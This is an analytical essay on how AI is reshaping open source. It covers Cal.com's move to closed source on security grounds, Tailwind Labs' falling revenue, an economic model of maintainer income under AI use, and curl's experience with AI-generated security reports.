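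On 14 April 2026 Cal.com made its main code private. Bailey Pumfleet, its co-founder and chief executive, gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (2026).

The company left a smaller public version, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence. In *Moving to closed-source*, Williams lists the features Cal.com removed, including team and organisation accounts, forms that route a visitor to the right member of staff, automated reminders, analytics, company-wide login and the log of booking changes. The scheduling engine, the booking pages and the connections to other apps remain. Former Cal.com interns maintain the project, and nobody offers a hosted version. Cal.diy's documentation recommends it only for "personal, non-production use".

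### The case for closing

Pumfleet argues that breaking into an application used to take a skilled person a long time, but now anyone can point an AI at public code and have it search systematically for flaws. Pumfleet therefore compares publishing the code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Competing AI scanners also report different flaws, so a company can't tell when it has found them all.

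This justifies closing the code only if AI finds flaws noticeably faster when it can read the source, attackers gain more from that than defenders do, and hiding a hosted service's code makes the service safer. Discourse, which makes open-source forum software and sells hosting for it, rejected Cal.com's conclusion within days. One of its founders wrote in *Discourse is Not Going Closed Source* (2026) that the company had worked in public for 13 years and would continue to, and that more than 22,000 communities now used its software.

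### How much does reading the code help?

AI finds real flaws in open code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had given only to selected partners. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws but only 62.4 percent as serious ones. The report doesn't show how many flaws the model would have found without the source code.

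A test by Hex Security, which sells automated security testing, addresses that question. Its founder, Huzaifa Ahmad, described the result in *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, a guest post that went up on Cal.com's blog the day before Cal.com closed its code, according to WhyOps. Ahmad reports that access to the source raised detection by about 20 percent on a public benchmark, so an attacker who would have found ten flaws from outside would find about twelve. But in a ZDNet article that Slashdot excerpted, Cal.com quoted Ahmad as saying that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit". The two figures may measure different things, since finding a flaw is only part of exploiting it, but the guest post describes a test only for the 20 percent figure. That test may understate how much source access helps attackers with large programs, because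 an outsider can see more of a small benchmark application than of a full commercial product.

The British government reached a similar view in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026). It advises departments that the flaws themselves and the speed of fixing them usually matter much more than whether attackers can read the source code, though AI may increase the advantage attackers gain from reading it.

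Discourse adds that AI doesn't need source code, because it can work on compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers install. Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source software. This matters a great deal to firms that ship programs, because their customers receive the whole program in compiled form. It matters less to Cal.com, a hosted service that keeps most of its program on its own servers. Outsiders see only the part that runs in the browser and how the servers respond.

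Access to a running service can be enough to find flaws in it. Ahmad's agents tested the live systems of 28 companies and found about 2,000 flaws, with at least one critical flaw in 65 percent of scans, though Ahmad doesn't say how often the agents could read the code. Strix, another security firm, had been reporting flaws to Cal.com in the weeks before it closed its code. Strix's *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026) accepts that AI has changed security but says the firm's tools routinely test services without seeing the code. Strix and Hex both sell the kind of testing they recommend.

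### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Discourse's best argument is that outside contributors and independent researchers can scan public code along with a company's staff. Closing the code leaves only the staff to scan it, while attackers keep probing the service from outside. Discourse fixed 50 security flaws in one monthly release after scanning its code with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for several days. It estimates that a full scan costs about $50 on a subscription, or $2,000 at retail prices, and says it spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security reviews the year before.

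But Discourse's own staff ran those scans, and a closed company can do the same with its own code. Cloudflare, for example, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its systems. A company that scans its private code can still read the source while attackers can't, but it gives up outside help. Discourse says hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches, but it has also paused cash rewards for reporting flaws, because AI now finds so many that it is hard to judge fairly who deserves payment. Outside reports are less useful to a company that can find most of the same flaws itself for $50, so the evidence on this point favours Cal.com more than Discourse acknowledges.

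Fixing flaws is now harder than finding them, especially for volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 flaws that it considered serious, and they had fixed 75. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, with 97 known fixes, according to the Anthropic dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). These counts are early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Still, several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic's corporate customers, using a different tool and model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

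So the premise that attackers gain more is most plausible for open projects with few people to fix vulnerabilities. Cal.com and Discourse both have paid engineers, and Discourse can send a fix to every site it hosts within hours. People who run their own copy are more exposed because they have to install each fix themselves. When Cal.com closed its main code, it left its self-hosting users with a version that fewer people maintain.

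### Does closing the code make the service safer?

Cal.com's code had been public for years, and the company cannot take back copies that others made. The British guidance, published on 14 May, warns that others may have copied even an obscure project. Shortly before it came out, NHS England had told its teams to hide several hundred code repositories because of AI scanning. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that independent researchers had already archived the affected code.

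Pumfleet's partial answer is that Cal.com had rewritten its systems for logins and customer data, so old copies of the code no longer describe the most sensitive parts of the service. But that also weakens the case for closing the code, because the public version had stopped being an accurate guide to the service before the company hid it. It's FOSS also notes how far the two versions had diverged. They still share some code, though. Williams describes engineers copying security fixes between the public and private versions while Cal.com maintained both, so a flaw in Cal.diy's booking code could still exist in the paid service.

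Kimmich and John argue that closing code because of what one powerful model can do makes sense only briefly. They cite a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four or five months earlier. This is a strong reason to fix flaws quickly but a weaker reason to publish code, because better models help attackers with or without the source, and nobody has shown that the advantage of reading it will shrink.

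Closing its source code probably makes Cal.com slightly harder to attack, provided the company keeps scanning the code as thoroughly as it would if the code were public. The British guidance warns that teams may not do this, and that keeping code private can make fixing it seem less urgent.

### Security or competition?

Discourse accepts that Cal.com acted in good faith but calls security "a convenient frame" for business pressures. Competitors can study an open product or host it more cheaply, users object to decisions in public, and investors ask why the company gives away what they paid for. Bleasel thinks cheap AI-built copies threaten companies like Cal.com most, because they offer customers what Cal.com offered Calendly's, a cheaper version of a product they already know. Sacra's *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model* also describes the change as a commercial decision, meant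 to make it harder for large companies to use the most valuable code without paying.

Cal.com's decision to hide its code is some evidence that it feared more than rival hosts, because a source-available licence would have been enough for that. It may have feared scanners, but it may equally have feared imitation, since an agent can read source-available code and write a substitute.

The features Cal.com withheld suggest a commercial motive. It removed what businesses pay for, including analytics and AI phone calls, and kept the code public for the booking system, which handles requests from strangers. But the withheld code also controls staff permissions and lets administrators act as other users, and a flaw there could do serious damage.

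The MIT licence suggests that copying was not Cal.com's main fear, unless the company thought its scheduling engine no longer mattered commercially. The licence lets a rival put the engine into a closed product without sharing any code, which the AGPL did not allow.

Later events could show more clearly whether Cal.com closed its code mainly for security or commercial reasons. Pumfleet hopes to reopen the code as the security situation changes. If scanners eventually find few flaws in the code and the company still keeps it private, the commercial explanation will look much stronger. Comparing break-ins at Cal.com and at similar open services would also help, but comparing reported flaws would not, because fewer outsiders can report flaws in code they can't see.

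### Licence changes in both directions

Other companies withdrew from open source before Cal.com, but they mostly kept their code readable and were trying to stop cloud providers from selling it. *The agency case for open source* gives dates for several of these changes.

| Company or project | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB (database) | Open source to source-available | 2018 |
| Elastic (search) | Open source to source-available, then added the AGPL | 2021, 2024 |
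| HashiCorp (Terraform) | Open source to source-available | 2023 |
| Redis (database) | Open source to source-available, later added the AGPL | From March 2024 |
| Zitadel (login software) | Apache to AGPL | Early 2025 |
| Cal.com | AGPL to closed, with a smaller MIT version | April 2026 |
| Mojo (programming language) | Opened | August 2026 |

Mojo had its first full release the week before, and its makers had promised since May 2023 to open its code (Willison, 2026). A programming language needs many users before it is worth much to anyone, so its owner has a reason to open it that a scheduling company lacks. Zitadel stayed open source but chose stricter license terms. In *Open Source in the AI Era, why Risk Transfer Became the Product*, its founder, Florian Forster, recalls that the public discussion was about cloud providers, but that the company also believed free users were already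 ceasing to become paying customers.

These cases show movement in both directions, but nobody seems to have counted licence changes across the industry, so it is unclear which direction is more common. Well-known companies that tighten their terms also attract more attention than small ones that open their code.

Restricting a licence can backfire, because others may keep developing the last open version. After HashiCorp's change, developers created OpenTofu from Terraform within weeks, and Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation likewise created Valkey from Redis. De Valk expects agents to make such forks easier to sustain, because they can do much of the tedious work of patching a program and keeping up with the original. But de Valk warns that an open licence doesn't prevent every kind of restriction. In 2024 Matt Mullenweg, who controls WordPress.org, barred the hosting company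 WP Engine from the site and interrupted plug-in updates for 200,000 websites, even though WordPress is open source.

### Users who can change their own software

Agents may also make open code more valuable to its users. Bleasel traces free software to a printer that MIT's AI Lab received in 1980. Richard Stallman had changed the old printer's software to tell people when their jobs were done, but could not get the source code for the new one. Few users since then have had the time or skill to make such changes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues in *My comment on Devtools must be open source (exe.dev)* (2026) that language models make the original idea of free software "much more feasible". He now asks an agent to download and build an unfamiliar program and returns ten minutes later to check the result.

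Willison was responding to David Crawshaw's *Devtools must be open source* (2026). Crawshaw's company, exe.dev, makes Shelley, an open-source coding agent. He had written a tool that hides the routine parts of a code change so reviewers can concentrate on the rest, and he built it into Shelley with a single prompt. A second instruction can have an agent fetch each new version of a program every night and reapply the user's changes. Crawshaw concludes that companies will want only products they can modify, and so will need the source code.

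Open code is also easier to give to an agent safely. Robin Linacre, a software developer in the British government, points out in *Using AI agents effectively without trusting them* (2026) that an agent working for hours on public code in an isolated environment has no secrets to leak. The owner of private code must first work out which parts are sensitive.

De Valk groups these advantages under agency, the ability to run, inspect, change and move software without a vendor's permission. Agency matters most when a vendor fails its customers. De Valk's examples include the International Criminal Court, which stopped using Microsoft 365 in 2025 when its chief prosecutor's access to email came into dispute. De Valk admits that most developers never read the code they depend on, and that the argument is nearly circular because open source offers these freedoms by definition.

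Its weakest point is the assumption that people want to use these freedoms. Willison concedes that even he does not yet habitually modify the software he uses. A founding engineer of Perfetto, an open-source developer tool, replies to Crawshaw in *Changing Devtools Is Cheap. Owning Them Isn't* that most users want someone else to make a tool reliable. Suppose an agent modifies a program for comparing versions of code, adding a mode that hides trivial changes. Months later, an update to the original program lets it recognise code that has moved between files. The agent can reapply the modification without conflicts, but only the user knows whether the mode should hide a function that has moved and also changed slightly. Anyone who has customised a dozen tools will face such questions often.

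One team's changes can also cause problems for colleagues. Teams at one large technology company made their own versions of Perfetto, and an engineer there is now struggling to merge them because each team uses the name for something different. The reply predicts that users will mostly add to a well-maintained core through its extension points. If that is right, many users could get the changes they want without seeing the source code, because closed vendors can provide extension points too.

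## Tailwind CSS: more use, less income

Cal.com won many customers through developers who first ran its code for free, while Tailwind Labs won its customers through people who read the documentation for its free software, Tailwind CSS. Since early 2023, use of Tailwind CSS has grown, but fewer people read the documentation and the company's income has fallen.

CSS is the language that sets the colours, spacing and layout of web pages. Tailwind CSS is an open-source toolkit that lets programmers set these with short names written directly into a page. For example, `text-center` centres a line of text. *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models* (Gooding, 2026) lists Shopify, GitLab, OpenAI and Claude.ai as Tailwind users.

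### How documentation produced sales

Tailwind has too many of these names to memorise, so programmers looked them up on its documentation site. There they came across Tailwind Plus, a proprietary collection of ready-made page designs and components. In an interview for Tighten's *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, called the documentation the only place where the company could show its commercial products. Buyers paid once, $299 for one person or $979 for a team of up to 25, and got everything the company made from then on, so the company needed a steady flow of new customers.

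AI reduced sales in two ways. Programmers began asking an AI which Tailwind class names to use instead of looking them up in the documentation, so fewer of them saw the paid products advertised there. They also began asking AI to write the kinds of page elements that Tailwind Plus sells.

### The January announcement

In November 2025 a developer offered to add a plain-text version of the documentation for AI tools to read. On 7 January 2026, after a commenter complained about the wait, Wathan turned the proposal down and explained that he had laid off three of the company's four engineers the day before. He blamed "the brutal impact AI has had on our business". According to his figures, reproduced in Willison (2026), traffic to the documentation was about 40 percent lower than in early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80 percent, although Tailwind was more popular than ever.

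The layoffs left three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee, according to The Decoder's *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*. Over the Christmas break, Wathan had made a proper financial forecast and found that the company would run out of money to pay its staff in about six months. Revenue had fallen so slowly that he had got used to the decline.

Wathan said on GitHub (adamwathan, 2026) that he would like to offer documentation for AI tools if he could do so without losing more visitors. Refusing probably protected little, because, as Gooding points out, AI companies already collect the documentation when they crawl the web. By contrast, Nuxt, another web framework, made its paid components free and published AI-readable documentation after Vercel bought it. Unlike Tailwind Labs, Vercel sells hosting, so it can gain from wider use of Nuxt even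 if nobody visits the Nuxt site.

### Fewer visits explain only part of the fall

Wathan also said on his podcast that Tailwind was about three times as popular as it had been when documentation traffic peaked. The table uses his figures for a rough breakdown, with each early-2023 level set at 100. It assumes that he measured the fall in revenue from the same date.

| | Early 2023 | January 2026 |
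|---|---|---|
| Use of Tailwind | 100 | about 300 |
| Visits to the documentation | 100 | about 60 |
| Revenue | 100 | about 20 |
| Visits per unit of use | 1 | about 0.2 |
| Revenue per visit | 1 | about 0.33 |

Revenue fell to 20, whereas the loss of visits alone would have cut it only to about 60, so each remaining visit brought in about a third as much money as before. AI's ability to produce page designs probably accounts for much of that drop. Gooding quotes a commenter who observed that Tailwind's paid product was text that needed little configuration, which made it about as easy to automate as anything could be. The lifetime price may also have contributed, since some of the people who kept visiting had presumably bought already. *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, a later interview from Startups For the Rest of Us, lists the reliance on one-time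 purchases among Wathan's hard lessons.

So Tailwind Labs lost income from a closed product that had become easy to replace. In that respect the company resembles Adobe's smaller competitors more than a volunteer project. Wathan told Tighten that the popular account, in which people lost their jobs because of AI, was not "quite as black and white" as that. He is enthusiastic about AI, and more frustrated that he can't find a way to support eight people with a program that millions use.

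### Sponsors step in

The announcement spread widely and attracted sponsors. Google AI Studio, Vercel and Supabase publicly committed to sponsorships within days, according to Particle's *AI Disruption Forces Tailwind to Cut 75% of Engineering Staff*. The online shop Gumroad also joined. Some of the new sponsors had ignored Wathan when he approached them earlier.

Wathan called this the best kind of revenue, because the sponsors depend on Tailwind and expect him only to maintain and improve it. He also doubted that it would last, because sponsorship felt to him like charity, which companies cut first when times get hard. He thought some sponsors had joined for the good publicity. He wanted to go back to selling something worth more to customers than it cost them.

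According to the more cheerful summary of the later interview, a candid podcast episode "accidentally turned everything around". The episode notes also mention a new product, ui.sh. Wathan had told Tighten that he was looking for a good way to design interfaces with AI, so the product may have come out of that work. The partner programme is still running. Mintlify, which sells software for writing documentation that AI agents can read, has a partner page on the Tailwind CSS site. Tailwind Labs doesn't appear to have published revenue figures since January, so outsiders can't tell whether sponsorship has replaced the lost sales or only delayed the company's financial problems.

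### A model of lost engagement

Two weeks after Wathan's announcement, four economists published a model of the same problem that covers open-source software as a whole. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, compare what AI gives users with what it takes from maintainers. Their model, before AI arrives, works like this:

1. A developer pays to build a package without knowing how good it will be.
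2. The package turns out to have a certain quality. Most packages are poor and a few are excellent.
3. The developer publishes the package if the total reward covers the fixed cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The total reward is the reward per user times the number of users, and better packages attract more users.
4. Developers go on starting projects until the expected gain from one only just covers the cost of building it.

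"Reward" covers reputation, job offers and consulting work as well as sales. New packages also build on existing ones, so a richer supply of open-source software makes the next package easier to develop.

The uneven quality in step 2 matches GitHub data, where only 10.32 million of about 125 million repositories have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a "like". Developers also collect only a small part of the value they create. In the model, their costs come to about 0.1 percent of what users gain, so there are too few packages even before AI.

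AI then gives each user a choice between working with a package directly and leaving it to an agent. The share who use AI is

*v* = *z*^*t* / (1 + *z*^*t*)

where *z* is how productive the AI route is compared with the direct one, and *t* is how easily users switch between them. Koren and colleagues set *t* at 3 or 4, based on field experiments in which AI help made programmers 26 to 56 percent more productive. With *t* = 3, half of users choose AI when the two routes are equally productive. The share is 34 percent when AI is a fifth less productive, 70 percent when it is a third more productive, and 89 percent when it is twice as productive. Small improvements around the point of equality therefore move many people at once.

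If developers used AI but the users of their packages did not, everyone would gain. With *v* at 70 percent, developers would start 16 percent more projects, the number of published packages would stay the same, and users would be about 5 percent better off because the published packages would be better. But when users switch too, the maintainer's reward per user falls in proportion to 1 − *v*, because Koren and colleagues assume that a user who goes through an agent gives the maintainer nothing.

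### The case where 70 percent use AI

Three more parameters determine the size of the damage. The paper sets β, the share of existing software in the cost of building new software, at 1/3. γ is 3, and a higher value means packages are more equal in quality. σ describes how easily users can swap one package for another and is about 1.5.

The number of projects that developers start changes by a factor of 1 − *v* raised to the power

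1 + β(1/σ − 1/*t*) / (1 − β/γ)

With *t* = 3, the power is 1 + (1/9)/(8/9), or 1.125. The other results take the same form.

| Compared with a world without AI | Formula | At *v* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | 1 − *v* | 30% |
| Published packages | 1 − *v* | 30% |
| Projects started | (1 − *v*)^1.125 | 26% |
| Average quality of published packages | (1 − *v*)^0.042 | 95% |
| User welfare | (1 − *v*)^0.375 | 64% |

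The change in user welfare is the product of three effects. AI makes each package about 1.49 times as useful. The number of packages falls to 30 percent of what it was, which multiplies welfare by 0.45 because fewer people find one that suits them. Slightly lower quality multiplies it by 0.95. The product is 0.64, so users lose about a third of their welfare even though every package is much easier to use.

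Quality falls because fewer projects compete for users, which lets weaker ones earn enough to be worth publishing. (The paper's introduction describes the quality threshold for publishing as rising, but its formulas have it falling.)

### How much income maintainers could lose

Koren and colleagues next calculate how far the reward per user could fall before developers start fewer projects than they did without AI. Lower building costs leave room for only a small fall. Existing software accounts for a third of the cost of building, so making it 1.49 times as useful cuts that cost by only 12 percent. Developers respond more strongly to rewards than to these savings, so in the model the reward can fall by at most 11 percent.

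If 70 percent of users go through AI and maintainers' income falls by 11 percent, each of those users must bring in at least 84 percent as much as a direct user. If they instead bring in nothing, at least 84 percent of maintainers' income must come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company contracts.

The 84 percent figure assumes the goal is to keep the number of new projects constant. Users can be just as well off with fewer projects, since AI makes each package more useful. By the same formulas, user welfare stays at its old level if the reward per user falls by 45 percent, which requires AI-mediated users to yield only about 35 percent as much as direct users. That target is much easier to meet, but it is still far above the zero assumed in the main case.

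### Does AI use replace engagement?

The best evidence that it does comes from Stack Overflow, whose decline began before ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose study the paper cites, compared it with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older trend. They found that ChatGPT had cut activity on Stack Overflow by about 25 percent within six months. AI probably contributed a lot to the much larger fall since then too, but that isn't backed by the same kind of comparison.

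Koren and colleagues also show that downloads of Tailwind rose while Stack Overflow questions about it fell. But maintainers earn nothing directly from those questions. Koren and colleagues' main evidence that lost engagement leads to lost income is Wathan's account, but Tailwind's revenue fell partly because AI could replace the paid product.

An article discussed on the forum Tildes under the title *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* attributes experiments with six coding models to Koren and colleagues. Packages that the models often recommended reportedly gained many downloads but little of the engagement that supports maintainers. This would be direct evidence for the central assumption of the team's economic model. But the main text of their 23 January paper describes no such experiments, and neither the data nor the method seems to be public. There is no sign of a revised version,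 and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, which also issued the paper, lists it with the same abstract.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The model has a fixed number of users, but Tailwind's use tripled. With three times as many users, the total reward in the 70 percent case would be 90 percent of its old level, just enough to keep developers starting as many projects as before. It is uncertain whether open-source software in general will gain that many users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no rise in total usage, which supports assuming a fixed number of users for finished apps. But the model's typical user assembles software from packages, and the number of new apps is a better guide than total usage to how many such people there are.

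The model also holds the cost of publishing fixed, although agents can write documentation and prepare releases. Socket's *AI has taken over open source* (2026) estimates that AI has more than doubled the number of new packages each month on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The evidence is indirect. AI uses em dashes often, and more than 30 percent of recent packages had them in their introductory files, compared with about 5 percent normally. If agents cut the cost of publishing and maintaining a package by 70 percent, the same as the fall in reward, then in the model the number of published packages and user welfare both stay where they were before AI. But agents also create work for maintainers, such as dealing with the flood of poor contributions to projects like curl, so nobody knows how much the total cost has fallen.

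A rise in new packages doesn't by itself refute the model, because in its short-run version developers start more projects, most of which no one uses. A count of new npm packages also doesn't show which ones are useful.

In the model, every AI-mediated user still uses somebody's package. In practice, an agent may write the code itself, as Karpathy's did when it extracted 150 lines from PyTorch. Maintainers of small packages then lose use as well as engagement, which is worse for them than the model implies. Users lose less than it implies, because they don't need a package that an agent can replace in a minute.

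The model also leaves out proprietary competitors, as Koren and colleagues acknowledge. Closed vendors can charge for access directly, so they need not lose income when an agent uses the program on a user's behalf. Some users who could no longer find a good open package would presumably buy a closed one, and so lose less than they do in the model. Because the model covers only open-source software, it can't show whether the two markets are converging.

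The most important assumption is that all income depends on direct engagement. Many employers pay staff to work on open-source projects, and those salaries don't depend on documentation visits. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that put organisations' yearly contributions to open source at $7.7 billion, most of it in employees' time. If half of maintainers' reward came from such sources and AI-mediated users still generated no income from direct engagement, the paper's formulas imply that the reward per user would fall by 35 percent and developers would start about a third fewer projects, but users would be 14 percent better off than before AI.

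Some maintainers never sought income. Bleasel distinguishes people who publish code to build a business from those who want to look like contributors and those who do it for love and expect nothing in return. Only the first group clearly fits the model. The second group could lose the attention it wants if agents choose the packages. The third group has the least to lose, although a project can exhaust its maintainer even when no money is involved. 404 Media's article on the paper, *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*, raises the question of who will produce the next Linux if the maintainers of small projects give up.

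### A number taken from video games

Koren and colleagues found no direct estimate of σ for open-source packages, so they used a 2005 study of how the variety of video games affected US demand for consoles between 1994 and 2002. They think packages are harder to swap for one another than games, so they treat 1.5 as an upper limit. The table changes one parameter at a time, with 70 percent of users on AI. Changing σ also changes γ, because the paper derives γ from the ratio between the two.

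| Change | Projects started | User welfare | Largest tolerable fall in reward | Needed from each AI user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the paper's values, *t* = 3) | 26% | 64% | 11% | 84% |
| Packages harder to swap (σ = 1.2) | 24% | 50% | 11% | 84% |
| Packages easier to swap (σ = 2) | 28% | 80% | 12% | 83% |
| Users switch to AI more easily (*t* = 4) | 25% | 57% | 9% | 88% |
| Software a larger part of costs (β = 2/3) | 21% | 60% | 20% | 72% |

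The video-game figure hardly affects the income result, but it greatly affects how much users lose. If Koren and colleagues are right that packages are harder to swap than games, users lose more than a third of the value. The income result is more sensitive to β, for which the paper gives 2/3 as the highest plausible value. Even at that value, AI-mediated users would have to yield 72 percent as much as direct users.

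The table omits the number of published packages because it falls to 30 percent in every row. In the model, that number is proportional to the reward per user, so the 30 percent follows from the assumption that agents bring maintainers no reward.

### Which packages agents choose

The model also treats an AI as neutral between packages, but Batikas (2026) found otherwise in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*. GitHub Copilot fully supported Python but not R, and the number of people with access to it rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 in October 2021. Batikas compared 36 months of data on 1,351 packages that exist in both languages.

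Downloads of the Python versions rose by 10.3 percent relative to the R versions. Forks, which are copies of a project's code that people often make in order to change it, rose by only 2.6 percent. Other projects began building on a package more often only if it was already in the top quarter. Models like the one behind Copilot suggested those popular packages 2.33 times as often as others. The resulting loss of variety was equal to losing about 28 of 961 equally popular packages.

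That is about 3 percent, far from the 70 percent in the model's main case. The cause is also different, since the packages still exist but developers build on fewer of them. But Copilot at the time completed lines of code and left the choice of packages to the programmer. Batikas expects a larger effect from agents that choose packages themselves.

This favours Tailwind, at least in use. Wathan says all the AI tools produce code that uses it, which helps explain how it could triple in popularity while visits to its website fell. A newer rival would find it harder to get noticed.

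### Whitacre's reply

Chad Whitacre, who works on ways to fund open source and questioned the $8.8 trillion estimate of its value, answered the economists in February. *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money* (Whitacre, 2026) accepts that the problem is real and that Tailwind "dramatically proved them right", but argues that it is a problem for one kind of business. Whitacre defines open source as a way for communities to develop software. On this view, Tailwind Labs subsidised an open-source project that can continue without the subsidy.

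Whitacre's main counterexample is OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger vibe-coded. Within about three months it became the 14th most popular project on GitHub, with more stars than the official copy of Linux. Steinberger was putting it into a foundation rather than building a company on it. Whitacre also lists respected programmers who now use agents, including Linus Torvalds and Wathan himself. He expects agents to let competent developers make contributions they never had time for.

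The distinction between a project and the business that pays for it is right. The paper's title ignores it, but the body ties its conclusion to "the traditional business model". OpenClaw is weaker evidence because stars measure attention in the first months, when a new project gets plenty of it, while the paper's argument concerns who will still be fixing bugs years later. Steinberger also gained a lot in reputation, which is one of the rewards in the model, but most projects that an agent installs without mentioning them won't improve their authors' reputations.

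Tailwind's case fits Whitacre's view so far. The company lost most of its engineers, but the free program is still available, and companies that depend on it are paying for its upkeep. Wathan is unsure whether the sponsorships can last.

### Paying maintainers by use

To fund open-source work without slowing AI down, Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians by number of plays. The economists think collecting the data would be cheap because AI companies can already see which packages their tools import.

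Such payments would remove the conflict that led Wathan to refuse the AI-readable documentation. If each use by an agent earned the company something, he would want Tailwind to be as easy as possible for agents to use. But the payments would have to be substantial. By the model's formulas, a person using the software through an agent would have to bring in between 35 and 84 percent of what a direct user used to, depending on whether the aim is to keep users as well off as before or to keep developers starting as many projects.

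Whitacre once proposed something similar, adding a line for open source to cloud providers' invoices, and discussed it with a couple of companies. Whitacre came away convinced that the "coordination and will" the economists call for are hard to obtain. Many musicians are also unhappy with what Spotify pays. If Batikas is right about agents' preferences, payment by use would send most of the money to packages that are already popular. Download counts are also easy to inflate, and paying for them would give people a reason to do it.

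In September 2026, Laurie Voss, who co-founded the company behind npm, suggested a different way to pay maintainers. Voss argues that thirty years of voluntary schemes haven't paid them, but businesses already pay firms such as JFrog, Docker and Sonatype to supply packages, and those firms could automatically pass part of the fee to the maintainers. This wouldn't need the AI companies' cooperation, and registries can count installs by both people and agents.

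Either scheme could pay for Tailwind CSS, which agents still install, but wouldn't bring back sales of Tailwind Plus, because an agent that designs a page from scratch doesn't install anything as a substitute.

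## curl and the evidence on who contributes

Tailwind Labs lost the visitors who used to become its customers. Open-source projects also depend on their users, who report bugs, send fixes and sometimes become maintainers. AI has made reports and fixes much easier to write, but somebody still has to check them.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. Its library, libcurl, has an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. No company owns the project. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish developer, has led it for almost thirty years, and companies that buy support contracts fund his full-time work on it.

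### Why curl stopped paying for security reports

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, paying outsiders who reported real security flaws. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the programme uncovered 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Of the 477 reports it received in its first five and a half years, about 15 percent described real vulnerabilities, 19 percent described ordinary bugs, and the rest described neither. The team could usually dismiss the worthless reports in minutes, so they did little harm.

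In 2025 the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5 percent. AI could now write a long, convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist, and the team had to work through the code to discover this. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. At 5 percent, the team had to handle 20 reports to find one real flaw, or 30 to 240 hours of work. Stenberg pointed out that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl.

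The payments ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg also blamed people who argued at length that their finding was serious but wouldn't help fix it. He suspects that the money attracted many of the bad reports. Money can't be the whole explanation, because the programmes for Ruby, Node and Rails also paid and received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer.

### From false reports to real ones

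When the bounty ended, curl moved its security reporting from HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, to GitHub. It received fewer reports in February. But in *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg lists fifteen shortcomings of GitHub's system, such as the lack of a way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

Reports then arrived faster than ever, and most were good. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the rate of reports had doubled since 2025 and that the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as real vulnerabilities. By those figures, curl was learning of them about six times as fast as in 2025.

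| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One Anthropic scan, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% |

Better AI tools are the most likely cause. Dropping the reward might have discouraged bad reports, but it doesn't explain the large increase in good ones. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Linux, Firefox and Git, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, though his social media poll was informal.

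In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg rejects the advice that maintainers should ignore anything an AI wrote, arguing that ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed and that false reports have practically disappeared since the spring. But a report of a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false one, because someone has to judge how serious the flaw is, write the fix, work out which releases contain it and publish a warning. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending so much of his time on them, almost all of it, that his wife told him she was worried about his hours.

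The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that this was possibly the team's best decision in a long while. Companies with support contracts could still get help during the pause, but no new company signed up.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last report had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Users had never run into most of the bugs. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as during the entire bounty program.

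### Rules for outside code

Proposed code changes have given curl less trouble, because about 200 automated checks must pass before anyone reads a change. Other projects have written new rules. Mitchell Hashimoto, the HashiCorp co-founder who now makes Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, explained why in January. The effort of writing code used to hold back careless contributions, he wrote, and their number had since risen at least tenfold (mitchellh, 2026).

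| Project | Rule for outside code |
|---|---|
| Linux | Contributors must label AI-assisted changes, and a person must sign for them |
| Rust | No "vibecoded" contributions |
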